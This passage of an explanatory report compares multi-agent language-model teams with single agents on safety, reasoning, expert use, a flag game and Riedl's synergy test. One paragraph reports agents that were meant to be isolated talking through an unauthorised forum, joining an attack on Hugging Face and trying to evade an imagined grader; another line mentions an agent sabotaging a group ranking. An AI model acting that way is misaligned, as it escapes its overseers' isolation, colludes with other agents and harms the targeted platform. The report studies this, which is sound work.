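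The evidence for the remedies is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences in safety. They did not assign the three behaviours, so those may only accompany some other cause of safety. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On news recommendations, the behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant.

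The study tested only Claude models, and both software tasks forced a choice between goals that no program could meet together. When the researchers repeated the ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 teams again did worse on ethics than a single agent. With an independent ethics lead, they did better than the single agent, but for most of the newer models the gap between teams and a single agent was smaller to begin with.

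A leader can also help agents that work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results on shared budgets. Stopping agents from ordering before they had read their messages improved results on food orders.

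### One agent or many?

Teams often use far more computation than the single agents they beat. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared the two on questions that required several linked facts. Single agents and teams had the same limit on thinking tokens, the word fragments a model writes while reasoning, and each team divided its limit among its members.

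They also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let C be everything the single agent has in front of it, M the messages a team passes along, and Y the right answer. The team makes M out of C, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has C could write the same messages itself and then answer as the team would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's. The argument assumes that the agent makes full use of C and that the team gathers no information of its own.

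The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions. The right-hand column gives the best of five team designs at each limit.

| Token limit | Single agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The team's lead at 100 tokens means little, because that is too few for useful reasoning. At higher limits the single agent led, but its advantage was almost gone at 10,000 tokens. Teams could do better when the context was hard to use. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the words with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% a chain of agents did clearly better. They tested only text questions, without tools, and could control the Gemini models' thinking only approximately.

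Teams are easier to justify when their members can collect new information. According to t3n, Anthropic's Research system beat a single agent by over 90% in the company's own tests, though it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A test by the AI company Cohere in October 2026 helps to separate the effect of using a team from the effect of better instructions. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* reports that agents had to rebuild 200 programs that they could run without seeing the code. With minimal instructions, a single agent passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average and a team passed 61.8%. With instructions to plan, build and then check, the single agent passed 57.7% and the team 63.1%. The single agent's gain from better instructions was more than half of the team's original lead, and the team cost four to seven times as much.

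Most of the remaining benefit came from exploration. A team whose workers helped only with research and planning scored 63.6% for $249, about the same as one that used workers at every stage for $510. Each extra worker at the planning stage ran the original program several more times, which gave the leader more information about it. Extra workers at the building stage did not add such information, and using more than four slightly lowered the score.

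Anthropic found a more even balance in a search for software bugs in August 2026 (summarised in 冷眸, 2026, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*). A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 bugs using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's bugs were in code that the independent agents had not been asked to search. On the same code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per bug. They had only 12 bugs in common, so a designer might gain by using both.

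### Teams and their best members

A team may include an expert and still fail to use what the expert knows. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four different models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table gives their accuracy on 100 questions from each of five tests.

| Test | Team | Team told who is the expert | Best single model | At least one member right |
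|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. Those figures compare the team with the last column, which uses the best member on each question. Nobody could reach that level without knowing in advance who would be right. The team trailed the best single model by 2 points or less on four tests and by 10.5 points on mathematics. A team that knew which member was the expert on each question beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but in practice nobody would have that information.

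The failure was clearer on a task where one agent knew more than the others. Teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and one agent had the US Coast Guard's reasoning. The team's ranking had 56% more error than that agent's own, and 59% more when the team was told who the expert was. The other agents tended to propose a compromise between the expert's view and their own. This averaging also limited the harm when one agent tried to sabotage the ranking. Groups of eight did worse than groups of two or four. The teams used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

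Adding members does not reliably help either. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares groups of three and five on a logic puzzle. Discussion improved scores by 0.068 in groups of three and 0.078 in groups of five, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The flag game

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) presents a simple test of how a group combines partial evidence. Each agent sees a small piece of the same national flag, and the group has to work out the country. In the main version, one agent at a time tells another its guess, and the listener remembers what it has heard. The score is the share of agents with the right answer at the end, averaged over many games.

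GPT-4o agents were more accurate after talking than in their first guesses, and groups of 16 were the most accurate. Smaller groups sometimes agreed unanimously on the wrong country. Larger groups rarely did, but they often split between the right country and one with a similar flag. In one example using the French flag, a group of 4 did not have enough evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Both flags have a red stripe beside a white one, so agents who saw only that part could keep supporting Peru.

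Part of the decline comes from how the researchers scored the game. If 60% of a large group chose France, the group scored 0.6, although a majority vote would have given the right answer. The result also depends on how agents communicate. When every agent could read all the others' guesses, telling agents to give those guesses more weight raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.81. In the one-to-one version, relying too much on others spread mistakes. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying conclusions from the game to deployed teams, so 16 is not a general limit on team size.

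They were partly responding to an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised forum. More than 90% of the 533 active agents joined the attack once agents on the forum had found a way in. A few agents misread a paper and believed that an automated grader would reject certain solutions. As the belief spread, the agents ended up pursuing a common goal that nobody had given them, and their efforts to avoid the imaginary check helped drive the attack.

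### Riedl's test for division of labour

A group of agents can succeed without any real division of labour, because it makes many attempts. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) proposed a way to tell such groups from ones that do divide the work. In the task, ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

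Identical agents can get stuck when their numbers must add up to a target. If the target is 53 and all ten agents give 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then give 6, the total is 60, which is too high. The group can reach 53 if seven agents give 5 and three give 6, but this requires the agents to behave differently from one another.

Riedl measured synergy, the kind of joint information that the simulated flock carried about predators. One of his measures is

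S = I(group's error now; its next error) − Σ I(agent's guess now; group's next error),

where the sum runs over the agents. Suppose the group's current error reveals one bit about its next error. If no agent's guess reveals anything on its own, S is 1. If each of two agents' guesses reveals the same bit, S is 1 − 2 = −1. Overlap between agents can therefore hide synergy, which is one reason why Riedl also used measures based on pairs and groups of three.

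He then compared the results with shuffled data. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, to test whether agents had stable roles. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, to test whether they were responding to the group's situation together.

Riedl gave GPT-4.1 agents one of three sets of instructions. Groups given only the rules of the game showed synergy over time but little coordination. Agents that were each given a different personality developed stable differences. When they were also told to think about what the others might do, their roles complemented one another as well. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises Riedl's finding that performance improved only if agents both differed from one another and worked towards the same result. The choice of model also mattered. Only about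 one in ten groups of a small Llama model solved the task, according to The Decoder's *A new information-theory framework reveals when multi-agent AI systems truly work*.

The groups with the basic instructions also had synergy, so high synergy is not the same as a high G. Riedl points out that the test also does not show that a team is better than one agent. A single agent that chose the total directly could easily solve this game by halving the range of possible targets each round. In Riedl's preliminary runs, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

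### Teams of a thousand agents

Anthropic's largest published projects used far bigger teams than any of these experiments. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows and a login screen.

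Another team of 1,000 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude. The team was about nine times as fast, but it also used a different model, so the figures do not show how much the size of the team contributed.

A formal proof is unusually easy to divide among agents without losing part of the goal. The coordinator can state each intermediate result exactly, and a computer can check its proof. Once a proof is accepted, other agents can safely use the result, even if the agent that proved it knew little about the whole argument. People still have to check that the final statement and its definitions mean what was intended. An operating system is harder to divide, because two parts that each pass their own tests can still fail together.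 Tests of the complete system can catch such failures if an agent is assigned to run them.
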